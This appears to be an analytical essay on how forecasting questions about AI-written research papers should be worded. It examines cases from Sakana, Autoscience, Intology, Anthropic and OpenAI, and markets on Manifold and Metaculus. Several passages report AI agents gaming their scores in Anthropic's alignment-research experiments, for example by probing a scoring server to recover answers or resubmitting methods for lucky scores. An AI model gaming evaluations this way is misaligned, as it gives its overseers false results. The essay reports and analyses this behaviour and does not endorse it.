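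Scientific American reported simply that one of the three papers was accepted. A question based on credible news reports would probably have resolved Yes, while one based on the workshop's list of accepted papers would have resolved No. Kalshi and Polymarket split similarly over Cardi B's halftime appearance.

"Presented" and "published" would have been ambiguous too. Sakana planned to give a talk about the project at the workshop, which a generous resolver might count as presenting the paper. When *Nature* published the article about the system in March 2026, the supplementary material included the full AI-written paper, so someone holding Yes shares could argue that a leading journal had published it. The better reading is that *Nature* published an article by eight humans, with the AI's paper as supporting material, but few question writers would have thought to specify this.

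A question could avoid these problems by having software judge the papers instead of a venue. Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer that combines five machine-written reviews into a decision. They compared its decisions with ICLR's on papers too recent to have been in its training data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS. But it recommended 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with 17% for the humans in the NeurIPS experiment. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers differ. Still, a question that relied on such a lenient reviewer would resolve Yes far too often, and a developer could keep generating papers until one passed.

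### Carl and the paper on refusals

Autoscience submitted four papers by Carl to ICLR 2025 workshops, and three were accepted. According to AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025), they were accepted in the Tiny Papers track. Undark reports that the reviewers did not know an AI was involved and that the papers had "varying levels of human input".

In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana criticized a rival group's Tiny Papers submissions. It did not name the group, but the details fit Carl. Sakana said that people had written the related-work section, polished the language and edited the citations and layout. It added that the reviewers had on average recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, had accepted the papers anyway.

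*Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* (Buntz, 2025) reports the differences Autoscience listed between its work and Sakana's. Three of Carl's four submissions were accepted, compared with one of Sakana's three. Carl's papers had gone through meta-review, and Autoscience said it had used standard workshops, while Sakana had chosen a niche one for negative results.

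Both companies have a point. Sakana's paper scored above the workshop's usual threshold but received no decision. If Sakana's footnote is right, Carl's papers were accepted with scores below what reviewers would normally want. In that case, the two systems would get opposite answers depending on whether "passed peer review" means that reviewers recommended acceptance or that the venue accepted the paper, and the phrase could mean either.

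Carl's next paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, matters more for safety research. An improved version of the system developed an idea from the earlier submissions into this full-length paper, which an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted. Carl trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads a network's internal state, to predict whether a chatbot would refuse a request based on its state at the very start of its answer. The probe was 93.1% accurate on examples not used in training.

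According to Buntz, Autoscience said that the only human edits to this paper were minor changes to citations and formatting. Under a strict reading of "entirely written by AI", the citation changes alone are enough to disqualify it, though that would be a silly reason to exclude a paper if the question is meant to measure whether AI can do safety research.

It is less clear what happened to Autoscience's papers afterwards than to Sakana's. ChadGPT's *Meet Carl*, a blog summary of the AI News report, states that Autoscience withdrew the earlier workshop papers to avoid controversy. That is thin evidence, so a resolver would want to ask the organisers. ICLR's website lists the full-length paper with its abstract, so a question about workshop acceptance could rely on a public page.

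Almost everything known about the human contribution to Autoscience's papers comes from Autoscience itself. Buntz (2026) reports in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* that the company raised $14 million from investors in March 2026. A company seeking investment gains from describing its system as autonomous, so criteria that accept a developer's announcement as proof risk resolving incorrectly. A venue requirement is still useful despite its faults. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read, and without a venue requirement, all of them would count as soon as someone posted them online.

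### Zochi at a main conference

Intology's Zochi got further than the other two systems. According to the company's announcement, which the LessWrong post *Zochi publishes a paper* reproduces, ACL accepted a paper by Zochi to its 2025 main conference. The paper, *Tempest*, is about red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find weaknesses in its safeguards. Its meta-review score was 4, which Intology says put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

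Intology's staff gave Zochi a general research area, and Zochi chose the specific problem, devised and programmed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People made the figures, fixed formatting and small writing errors, and checked the results and code before submission. They also wrote the replies to the reviewers without Zochi's help.

The replies to reviewers complicate Intology's claim that Zochi passed peer review "independently". At a main conference, authors can answer criticism before the final decision, and a good answer can save a paper from rejection. Nobody outside the review process can tell how much the replies helped Zochi's paper. According to Sakana, the workshop reviewers had no such exchange with the makers of The AI Scientist-v2, so the main conference was more demanding but also gave humans more chances to contribute. A question that requires acceptance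 at a main conference and bans all human help during review would exclude most papers that could realistically qualify, at least until conferences let an AI answer reviewers.

Intology kept its researchers as the authors and recommends naming AI systems in the acknowledgements. An ICLR workshop on trust in language models had earlier accepted a preliminary version, and ICLR's listing for *TEMPEST* names two human authors, Zhou and Arel. Searching bylines for AI systems would therefore have missed the strongest of the three cases at both venues.

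The two versions also make it unclear how many papers to count. Intology states that Zochi substantially improved the method and ran more experiments for the ACL submission, so the versions could count as two papers. But a forecaster who wants to know how much research AI is doing would not want to count one project twice because it moved up a tier. Carl's full-length paper, which grew out of a workshop submission, raises the same issue. The simplest fix is to count each project once, at the highest tier it reaches before the question closes.

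All three cases date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of the limit of what AI can do now. Lu and colleagues found that The AI Scientist produced better papers with newer language models, as judged by their Automated Reviewer. They still wrote in March 2026 that the system could not meet the standard of top conferences. But their workshop papers were about a year old by then, and the language models available at the end of 2026 are far stronger.

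The number of AI-written papers at the 2026 conferences is probably higher than the number announced. Companies that sell AI scientists benefit from publicising an acceptance, but an ordinary researcher whose AI did most of the work usually has no reason to. If a question counts only announced cases, forecasters are partly predicting whether people will announce their acceptances.

### The market on 100 citations

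Some question writers would rather ask whether other researchers use the work than rely on reviewers. For example, Manifold's market on a paper "solely authored" by an AI required a peer-reviewed journal to publish the paper with an AI as its only author, and other papers in peer-reviewed journals to cite it at least 100 times, all by the end of 2025. The release of the first AI Scientist in August 2024 prompted the creator to open the market.

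The trader who mentioned Sakana's plan to withdraw its papers also quoted the company's admission that the organisers could still have rejected the paper that passed review. Neither point affects how this market resolves, because its rules require a journal and the paper passed review at a workshop.

Traders also disagreed about when the AI's authorship had to become public. One expected a laboratory to submit a paper without revealing that an AI wrote it, then announce it for publicity. Another asked who would sign the submission and answer the editors without being listed as an author. Zochi's case suggests that this was a good question, because people did that work and kept their names on the paper. The criteria set no deadline for disclosure, so if a laboratory had revealed in February 2026 that an AI wrote a paper that already had 100 citations the previous December, both sides would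 have had a reasonable claim.

Citation counts differ between databases. A trader warned that Google Scholar gives higher totals than its competitors and is easier to manipulate. The creator had taken the figure of 100 from a list of well-known AI papers, checked which database came closest to the numbers on that list, and chose OpenAlex, a free index of research. But the criteria required citations from peer-reviewed journals, and OpenAlex also indexes preprints and conference papers, so its headline total can exceed the number of qualifying citations.

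Traders at one point put the chance of a Yes at 5%. Web searches turned up no record of how the market resolved. None of the three papers could have led to a Yes, because none was a journal article with an AI as its sole author.

The deadline would have made a Yes unlikely even if journals had accepted AI authors. *Nature* received the article on The AI Scientist in July 2025 and published it in March 2026, more than eight months later. On that schedule, half of the market's sixteen months would have passed before anyone could cite the published version, and the citing papers would then have had to go through journal review and publication themselves. The outcome therefore depended largely on how fast journals work. A citation threshold makes more sense if the citations are counted two or three years after the publication deadline.

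### Four wordings applied to the three papers

A question writer might choose any of the wordings below. The table uses Carl's full-length paper because it is the one on a safety topic.

| Wording | The AI Scientist-v2 | Carl | Zochi |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI is in the byline | No, because the workshop never published the paper | Only if the author list names Carl | No, the authors are human |
| Fully AI-generated and accepted anywhere | Unclear, because reviewers approved it but the organisers made no decision | No if edits to citations and formatting count, otherwise Yes | No, because people made the figures and answered the reviewers |
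| Accepted at a main conference | No | No | Yes, if the question allows that much human help |
| Formally published | No, unless the supplement in *Nature* counts | Only if a listing on a workshop's website counts | Yes, if the paper appears in the ACL proceedings |

No paper would qualify under a question that is strict about both authorship and acceptance. Requiring a paper to be "fully AI-generated" excludes Zochi's, which passed the hardest review, and requiring a final decision excludes Sakana's, which had the least human editing. A forecaster who correctly predicted how good AI research would be in 2025 could still have lost points on such a question.

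The criteria should state explicitly how to treat withdrawn papers. Sakana withdrew its paper out of respect for the norms of the field, and other careful laboratories may do the same. If withdrawal leads to a No, the question is less likely to resolve Yes when AI is doing good research, so P(Y | E) falls for a reason unrelated to ability. A better rule would count a paper if the organisers accepted it, or if they confirm in writing that they would have accepted it had it not been withdrawn. The second condition relies on the organisers' word, but they have less to gain from a Yes than the company does.

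Requiring publication makes sense when the aim is to count papers that other researchers can read and check. For a question about AI ability, acceptance is a better criterion and comes months earlier. Both kinds of question should probably specify the main conference. A question written now that asked only whether a workshop will accept an AI-written paper would almost certainly resolve yes, because Carl's paper came so close to meeting that criterion in 2025.

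## Safety research published outside peer review

Many alignment researchers publish outside conferences and journals. They post on their employer's website, on LessWrong (a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk), or on the Alignment Forum (which the same team runs for specialists). A question that counts only conference papers misses this work unless the researchers later submit it to a conference.

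The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, and in its first three years several hundred researchers wrote about 2,000 posts. The forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, argues that immediate publication and ratings by readers suit such a young field better than journals do. The forum's team hopes it will become the field's archive. Companies have their own outlets, such as Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which publishes technical reports on questions such as whether teams of AI agents are less aligned than single agents.

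Venues without peer review have weaker or less formal gatekeepers than a conference. Between 50 and 100 Alignment Forum members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Non-members' submissions have to pass a review. A company decides what appears on its own blog. If a question accepts anything on the Alignment Forum, a single member can make it resolve Yes.

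### A curated post that nobody knew an AI had written

Metaculus question 11940, *When will LessWrong first curate an AI-written post*, sets a higher bar. LessWrong's moderators curate a small number of posts to promote to all readers. Forecasters predict the date when the moderators will first curate a post by an AI, provided it "was not revealed to have been AI-written at the time of curation". This condition presumably has the same purpose as blind review, since moderators who don't know that an AI wrote a post have to judge it on its merits. The headline wording doesn't specify how much of the post the AI must have written.

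In June 2026 the question was still open, although its median forecast date, 4 September 2025, had passed nine months earlier. The question had 14 forecasters, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2024 to March 2027.

That is not necessarily a mistake, because the question asks when the moderators curated the post, and people might learn who wrote it years later. A forecaster in June 2026 could consistently believe that LessWrong had probably already curated such a post and that nobody had yet disclosed who wrote it. Some of the 14 forecasters may well have entered a date years ago and never updated it, and the published median does not distinguish between these possibilities.

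The question can resolve to a date only if someone confesses or proves that an AI wrote a curated post. Let *h* be the probability that LessWrong has curated a hidden AI-written post by some date, and *d* the probability that the truth would have come out by then. If nothing has come out, the probability that it happened anyway is

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

Suppose *h* is 50%. If hidden authorship nearly always becomes known (*d* = 90%), silence lowers the probability to about 9%. If it rarely becomes known (*d* = 10%), silence lowers the probability only to about 47%, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from it. The second case seems more likely, because an author who confesses admits to misleading moderators and readers. A company that wanted publicity for its model would have more reason to confess.

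The word "first" creates another problem, because an earlier case may come to light after the question resolves. If an author discloses in 2027 that an AI wrote a 2026 post, Metaculus can resolve the question to 2026. Someone else might then disclose in 2028 that an AI wrote a 2025 post, which would make the recorded answer wrong. The criteria need a rule that the earliest case known by a fixed date is final.

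A question writer could arrange a trial in advance instead of relying on confessions of AI authorship. LessWrong's administrators could agree to one, as the ICLR workshop's organisers did with Sakana AI. Authors would give a sealed statement of AI authorship to a third party, who would open it on the closing date. The moderators who choose posts for curation would not know which posts had statements. The trial would miss AI-written posts that were never registered, but a No would mean that the moderators judged none of the registered posts good enough to curate.

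### What LessWrong allows

LessWrong has had a stricter rule on AI text since about March 2026, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must put "LLM output" in a labelled block that names the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a human later edited it, and human text that a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover light edits, code, or facts and arguments that the author developed with a model's help but wrote up in their own words.

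The exemption for facts and arguments matters most for counting AI-authored research. If an AI agent thinks of a hypothesis, runs the experiments and analyses the results, and a researcher describes all this in their own words, the post needs no label. But a researcher who does all the work and has a model draft the text has to label nearly everything. The amount of labelled text would therefore show how much of the writing AI did, which is a poor guide to how much of the research it did.

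LessWrong's rule on labeling AI output is hard to apply even as a measure of writing. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, commented that he often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose in his style, and then edits the result. By his reading, the rule would have required him to label four of his popular alignment posts as AI output. The moderators replied that the posts were fine, and the site's detection software had given each a score of 0.0. The policy's footnote on what counts as "substantially" revised reads "We'll know it when we see it." If LessWrong curated a post like these, a resolver would still have to decide whether it was "AI-written", even with the author's public account of the writing process.

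The software now rejects posts by established users, as well as newcomers, if too much of the unlabelled text looks AI-generated. An AI-written post can therefore trigger a resolution of the Metaculus question only if it gets past the software and impresses the moderators, and its author may then have to admit to breaking the site's rules.

Openly crediting an AI with writing a post disqualifies it from question 11940, even though such posts are what someone counting AI-written alignment work would look for. Jan Kulveit, for example, credited Claude with writing two posts that a reader praised in the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, the site's 2025 policy.

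The section on AI agents in LessWrong's 2025 policy is still in force. An agent may type and submit a post, but the primary author must be an existing human account, and a human must put substantial thought into the post and vouch for it. The one exception is for an agent with little-known information and good reason to think that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. This exception might let an AI warn the public about something, but it is unlikely to produce a steady supply of research papers. A search for AI systems among LessWrong's primary authors will therefore find almost nothing, however much of the work AI systems do.

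The Alignment Forum's FAQ has no separate rule on AI-written posts. The forum shares a database with LessWrong, and its posts also appear there, so LessWrong's rule presumably covers them. A resolver who counts posts on both sites has to remove the duplicates.

Labelled blocks could still support a narrower question, such as how many posts above a stated score have most of their words in such blocks. Anyone could check the answer, but it would probably undercount AI-written posts because authors have a reason to avoid the label. Nanda said he would expect a labelled block to be "slop" (careless AI text). Some people would rewrite the text themselves or publish it elsewhere. Shortly before the rule changed, a LessWrong moderator put the chance that useful automated alignment research would come from AI companies first at more than 80%, and those companies can publish on their own websites.

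### Nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on AI agents that did alignment research. The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how a weak model can usefully train a stronger one. This problem is a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are.

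The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

A score of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

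The humans chose the problem and how to score it, built the datasets, supplied working code for the earlier methods, and ran a server that marked the agents' answers. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times the human baseline. The agents came up with the specific methods, designed and ran the experiments, analysed the results, and shared findings on their own forum.

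The agents also cheated. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct answers. On a mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. The researchers disqualified these entries but had not predicted the tricks. If a company published agents' results without checking them, those results would still count under a question with no quality standard.

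The 0.97 should be treated with some caution, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so could tune their methods to the test. The best method did carry over to new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems and found no significant gain. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, calls this idea the agents' most effective method. According to Wen and colleagues, it was "one of" the top ideas, with a score of 0.78. A resolver who needs such details should use the technical report.

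Anthropic acknowledges that it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and says the result doesn't mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. The report appeared on the company's own blog and lists five human authors, so it would not count under a question that requires a conference paper or one that requires an AI byline.

### 1,601 mini-papers

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The humans chose the behaviours and the benchmarks that measured them. Each team worked for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training a model for about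 half an hour and reading the score.

Before each training run, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" with a title, an abstract, a motivation, at least five references and a full description of the method, but no results. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't change its reasoning to fit the outcome. Another copy of Claude compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected it if the two didn't match. The agents produced 1,601 mini-papers across all the runs.

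The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents did equally well whether they chose their own starting point or started from a human's idea, which suggests they didn't depend on human guidance for the methods.

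Few of the 1,601 methods differed much from one another. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on earlier published work. For power-seeking behaviour, 95% used the same family of training methods. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 attempts, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.

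The paper has three human authors. Unlike Anthropic's mathematics papers, it doesn't list Claude as an author, even though Claude agents devised the methods and two of the human authors are affiliated with Anthropic or its fellows programme.

### One paper, none or 1,601

How many AI-authored safety papers these two projects produced depends on what the question counts.

| What the question counts | Weak-to-strong project | Alignment-failures project |
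|---|---|---|
| Papers with an AI in the byline | 0 | 0 |
| Public reports on methods that AI agents devised and tested | 1 | 1 |
| Problems on which the agents beat the human baseline | 1 | 7 |
| AI-written documents with a title, abstract and references | None reported | 1,601 |

In a hypothetical year with 3,000 human-authored safety papers, the AI-authored share would be about 0.03% if the August project counted as one paper and about 35% (1,601 / 4,601) if every mini-paper counted. No plausible disagreement about the size of the field would change the share that much.

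Counting the mini-papers would be a mistake, since they report no results and most are variations on a few ideas. Requiring papers to report results would exclude them for now. But the agents' system already attaches a score to each mini-paper afterwards, so a company could easily turn them into short papers with results and post them all. OpenAI's overnight release of mathematics papers suggests this is plausible. Counting each project once, as with Zochi's two versions, would keep such a release from inflating the total.

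*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives another reason to distrust large totals. The paper argues that much alignment research has no clear test of success, and that training pushes agents towards the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes. If so, a hundred papers that agree could all be wrong for the same reason, and outside peer review there may be no one responsible for noticing. The two Anthropic projects avoided part of this problem by using tasks with a measurable score, which also makes them less typical of the field.

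Both reports would ordinarily be read as human papers about AI research, because humans chose the questions and signed the reports, and the main claim in each is about what the agents can do. But the agents produced most of the technical findings, and a forecaster who wants to know whether AI does safety research would want to give that work some credit. It is probably most sensible to count each report once, provided the resolution criteria depend on who did the research, not on the byline. The question should also list the accepted websites and require the resolver to save copies on the closing date, because a company can edit or remove its own pages.

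Even a long list of websites would miss research that never becomes a paper. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. They wrote this up, but a company that did the same thing routinely might release a better-behaved model without publishing anything a resolver could count.

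## Defining how much of the work the AI must do

The number of papers by Anthropic's agents that count as AI-authored depends on how much human help the question allows. Most questions define this with a single word, such as "autonomous" or "written". Manifold's market on whether AI research will be mostly autonomous by June 2027 is unusual in setting a numerical limit. Its creator has bet $1,000 on No against Geby Jaff, the founder of Archivara. Because the stakes are equal, the bet makes financial sense for Jaff only if Yes is at least 50% likely. Traders thought Yes was much less likely than that, and the latest recorded price was 11% on 24 March 2026. That price may be badly out of date because it predates the mathematical results that AI systems produced from August onwards.

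The market resolves Yes if the judges find that AI agents produced at least 10 of the top 20 AI papers of December 2026. After receiving one high-level goal, the agent has to do everything from the literature review to the write-up. The human may approve or reject its work, or "minimally redirect" it at natural checkpoints.

### Fewer than ten short instructions

The main test is whether the human's hands-on contribution could be condensed into fewer than ten short instructions. In the question creator's example of a Yes, someone asks an agent to study how a type of model improves with size on coding tasks, then leaves it to work alone. Hours later the agent has results, plots and a draft, and the human tells it to try mathematics as well. The question resolves No if the human keeps catching errors and redesigning experiments, even if the agent did 80% of the typing.

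Condensing works well for encouragement. Anthropic reported that Claude reached a new result about the Riemann zeta function after "some encouraging prompts". A dozen "keep going" messages condense to one, which seems right because they contribute no ideas.

Judging human input by how far it could be condensed afterwards works badly for trial and error. A researcher might exchange 60 messages with an agent before finding the one dataset that gives a clear answer, but could then condense them all into "use this dataset". The criteria also exclude projects that needed dozens of back-and-forth iterations, so the same project passes one part of the test and fails another. Counting the messages the human actually sent, apart from bare encouragement, would avoid this conflict.

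The criteria exclude "substantive intellectual decisions at each step" by a human, but a project could still qualify if a human supplied its most important idea in one short instruction and then did nothing more.

People also do work before the agent starts. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, humans gave nine agents a problem and nine different starting directions. This can be counted as ten instructions in total, which is one too many, or as two per agent. Neither count includes the datasets and scoring server that the humans built.

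*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers after receiving an instruction document and two "skills" (reusable sets of instructions). People supplied no research input, but changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agents did. A judge could count the document as one instruction or as a hundred. The criteria should at least say that instructions written for a particular project count, wherever the human put them.

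### What the judges can see

A finished paper doesn't show how many instructions its authors gave the AI, so the judges need either the work logs or the authors' word. The market doesn't require anyone to supply logs.

Even a detailed log can leave out the instructions a person gave. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces three and a half hours of work by one Claude agent, with 54 messages from the model and 53 tool uses. Few papers include this much detail. But another copy of Claude had briefed that agent, inside a larger session that a person ran. A judge would need the log of the larger session to count the person's instructions.

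The criteria also don't say what judges should do when they can't tell whether an AI did enough of the work. If they default to No, the market could resolve No because evidence is missing. Suppose agents carried out the research for 60% of leading papers, but the judges could confirm it for only a third of those. They would expect to confirm four papers in 20, and the chance of confirming at least ten would be about 0.3%.

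The criteria also don't define "top 20". Papers published in December have hardly any citations by the following June, and companies with large audiences get more attention on social media. The judges could use awards from NeurIPS, which usually meets in December, but researchers submitted those papers months earlier. A list of new preprints would include research done with much newer models. The choice of list could therefore move the period being measured by half a year, which is a long time at the current pace. The simplest fix would be to name a ranking and save a copy on a fixed date, before anyone investigates who did the work.

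The criteria describe the judges as "pre-agreed", but in March 2026 they named only one, the Manifold user SemioticRivalry, and listed the other two as "TBD". They also don't specify how to combine the judges' votes. Suppose all three judges agree on five autonomous papers, and each finds another five that the others reject. Each judge has counted ten, so all three would vote Yes on the market. But if the judges vote on each paper separately, only five papers get a majority, which points to No.

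The creator trades on the market but promises to follow the judges' votes. The creator of another Manifold market, on when AI will surpass humans at AI research, sold their positions and stopped betting on it because the criteria were subjective.

### What a threshold of half can hide

If nine of the 20 papers were autonomous, the market would resolve No, just as it would if none were, even though nine would be a huge change from a few years ago. The table gives the chance of a Yes for different true shares of autonomous work, assuming that the 20 papers are like a random sample of the leading papers and that the judges make no mistakes.

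| Share of leading papers that agents carried out | Chance that at least 10 of 20 qualify |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 60% | 87% |

Even if the share rose from zero to 30%, the market would still have a 95% chance of resolving No. A forecaster who expected that rise and one who expected no change could both reasonably give Yes a probability of 5% or less, so the market price wouldn't distinguish between their views.

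Asking how many of the 20 papers qualify would fix this with almost no extra work, since the judges have to assess each paper anyway. It would also make individual mistakes matter less. With a threshold of ten, one misjudged paper can reverse the outcome and move $1,000.

### Failed runs and picking the best

A human could give an agent 50 different goals, throw away 49 of the resulting papers and publish the remaining one. The bet's criteria seem to allow this, because the human only approves or rejects the work.

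OpenAI did something similar on a large scale with the mathematics papers it released in October 2026. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company tried its model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and released 722 manuscripts, or about one for every five or six problems. In August, OpenAI had announced ten results from its model Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI researcher who acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many in the announcement.

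Whether this selection counts as human help depends on how people do it. A computer can check a formal proof, so choosing the proofs that pass takes no mathematical judgement. Much alignment research can't be checked this way, so someone who picks the best of 50 drafts has to decide what good research looks like, and that may be the hardest part of the job.

A Manifold market on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, explicitly allows an automatic grader to pick the best of several outputs from a model, since the humans in the comparison could also see their scores while they worked. A question about safety papers could likewise allow selection by an automatic score, count selection by a human reader as human input, and require the authors to report the number of runs.

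### An *Annals* paper for $100,000

Another approach is to ask what AI can do, whether or not anyone publishes a paper. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) is a Manifold market based on a bet between Tamay Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt. It is about whether the best models of March 2030 will be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025. The AI must work autonomously, with "no detailed guidance" relevant to the mathematics, and may use $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt decides the outcome.

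This removes the need for a list of top papers, and no journal has to accept anything. The budget also offers a way to deal with failed runs. A trader asked whether it was enough for a few runs out of thousands to succeed, or whether the expected cost of a successful paper had to be $100,000 or less. Another trader assumed the second but recommended checking with Besiroglu. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is

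*c* / *p*.

If each run costs $20,000 and 10% of runs produce a good paper, the expected cost per good paper is $200,000. Each run is well within the budget, but the system fails the test once the cost of failed runs is included. Including the expected cost per good paper in the criteria would therefore stop a developer from passing by repeating runs until one succeeds, as long as the developer reported every run.

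The private bet ended early. Litt had offered three-to-one odds against Besiroglu's $250 stake, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that Litt wrote in February 2026 that he expected to lose. He conceded in early August, after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results. Litt told Be Giant that the event "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon.

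Two people can end a private bet whenever they agree to, but the market's traders never agreed to an early concession. Someone holding Yes shares could argue that the judge had ruled in their favour, while someone holding No could quote the same judge saying that the event hadn't happened. The criteria should have said whether the judge's expectations were enough to resolve the market.

In the market's comments, Litt wondered what to do if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, and said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the situation was unclear. In August he described almost exactly that situation, with AI producing high-quality work but only in what he called a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do. He had expected that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them.

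### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of "autonomous"

Under a clarification added to the market in May 2025, AI generally had to show that it could produce such papers repeatedly, but a single exceptional autonomous achievement, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, would also be enough. This probably seemed a safe example because few people expected such a proof within five years, but one arrived 18 months later.

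Levent Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. In his statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes combining two ideas from a simpler "toy" setting and writes "I guided us to the right situation". He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and relied on a machine-written summary to describe them. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

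Besiroglu's market stood at 56% in December 2025 and 63% on 19 April 2026, and web searches turned up no record of how it treated the proof. The proof doesn't qualify on a strict reading, because the clarification still requires an autonomous achievement and Alpöge guided the mathematics. The lack of a conventional paper could also count against it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that Alpöge released computer code that software can check, with no such paper in English. But Litt had promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases and had already conceded the bet, so a Yes seems much more likely.

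Other questions would treat the same proof quite differently:

| Question | What it requires | Likely treatment of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The $1,000 bet's test, if applied to mathematics | Human contribution fits in fewer than ten short instructions | Could pass, if Alpöge's guidance was brief |
| Manifold's market on the Millennium Prize Problems | People add no new mathematical insights | Fails if the guiding ideas were Alpöge's |
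| Manifold's market on who proves the Riemann hypothesis | Traders choose between human, AI, collaboration and no proof | Collaboration, once a prestigious journal publishes it |
| Litt's separate bet on the Riemann hypothesis | A proof exists by the end of 2026 | Counts, and Litt lost |

The first two rows conflict because the length of an instruction is barely related to its mathematical value. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* allows people to prompt the model but not to contribute an insight. This rule is closer to what most people mean by autonomy, but it is harder to check. For example, Alpöge calls one of the ideas in the toy setting "new and shocking", and a resolver would need to know whether he or Claude thought of it.

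A question is easier to settle if it has a separate outcome for human–AI collaboration. In Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, traders in February 2026 gave a collaboration a 20% chance and an AI working alone 3%. A single question about an "AI proof" would not have shown how traders expected the work to be divided. But "collaboration" still covers everything from an AI that checks a few calculations to one that does nearly all the work.

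A resolver could also defer to an outside body. Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem* leaves it to Epoch AI, the research group whose list of open problems the question uses, to distinguish AI work from collaborative work. This helps only if the outside body has a rule. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. Its president said that the prize rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

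The key issue is whether Claude would have found the proof without the guidance, and we can't tell from Alpöge's account. A forecasting question about capability can be tested by giving the model a comparable unsolved problem with no hints. Running it again on the Riemann hypothesis would show little now that the proof is public. No such test can settle who wrote an existing paper, so a question about authorship needs a rule based on the contributions people actually made.

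### Autonomous research that its judges rejected

An agent can also work almost entirely alone and produce a bad paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took papers that two research teams had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. They gave agents each paper's central question without the findings, which the agents couldn't look up because they weren't online. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for a conference.

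One question was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for computing. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing setup, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers.

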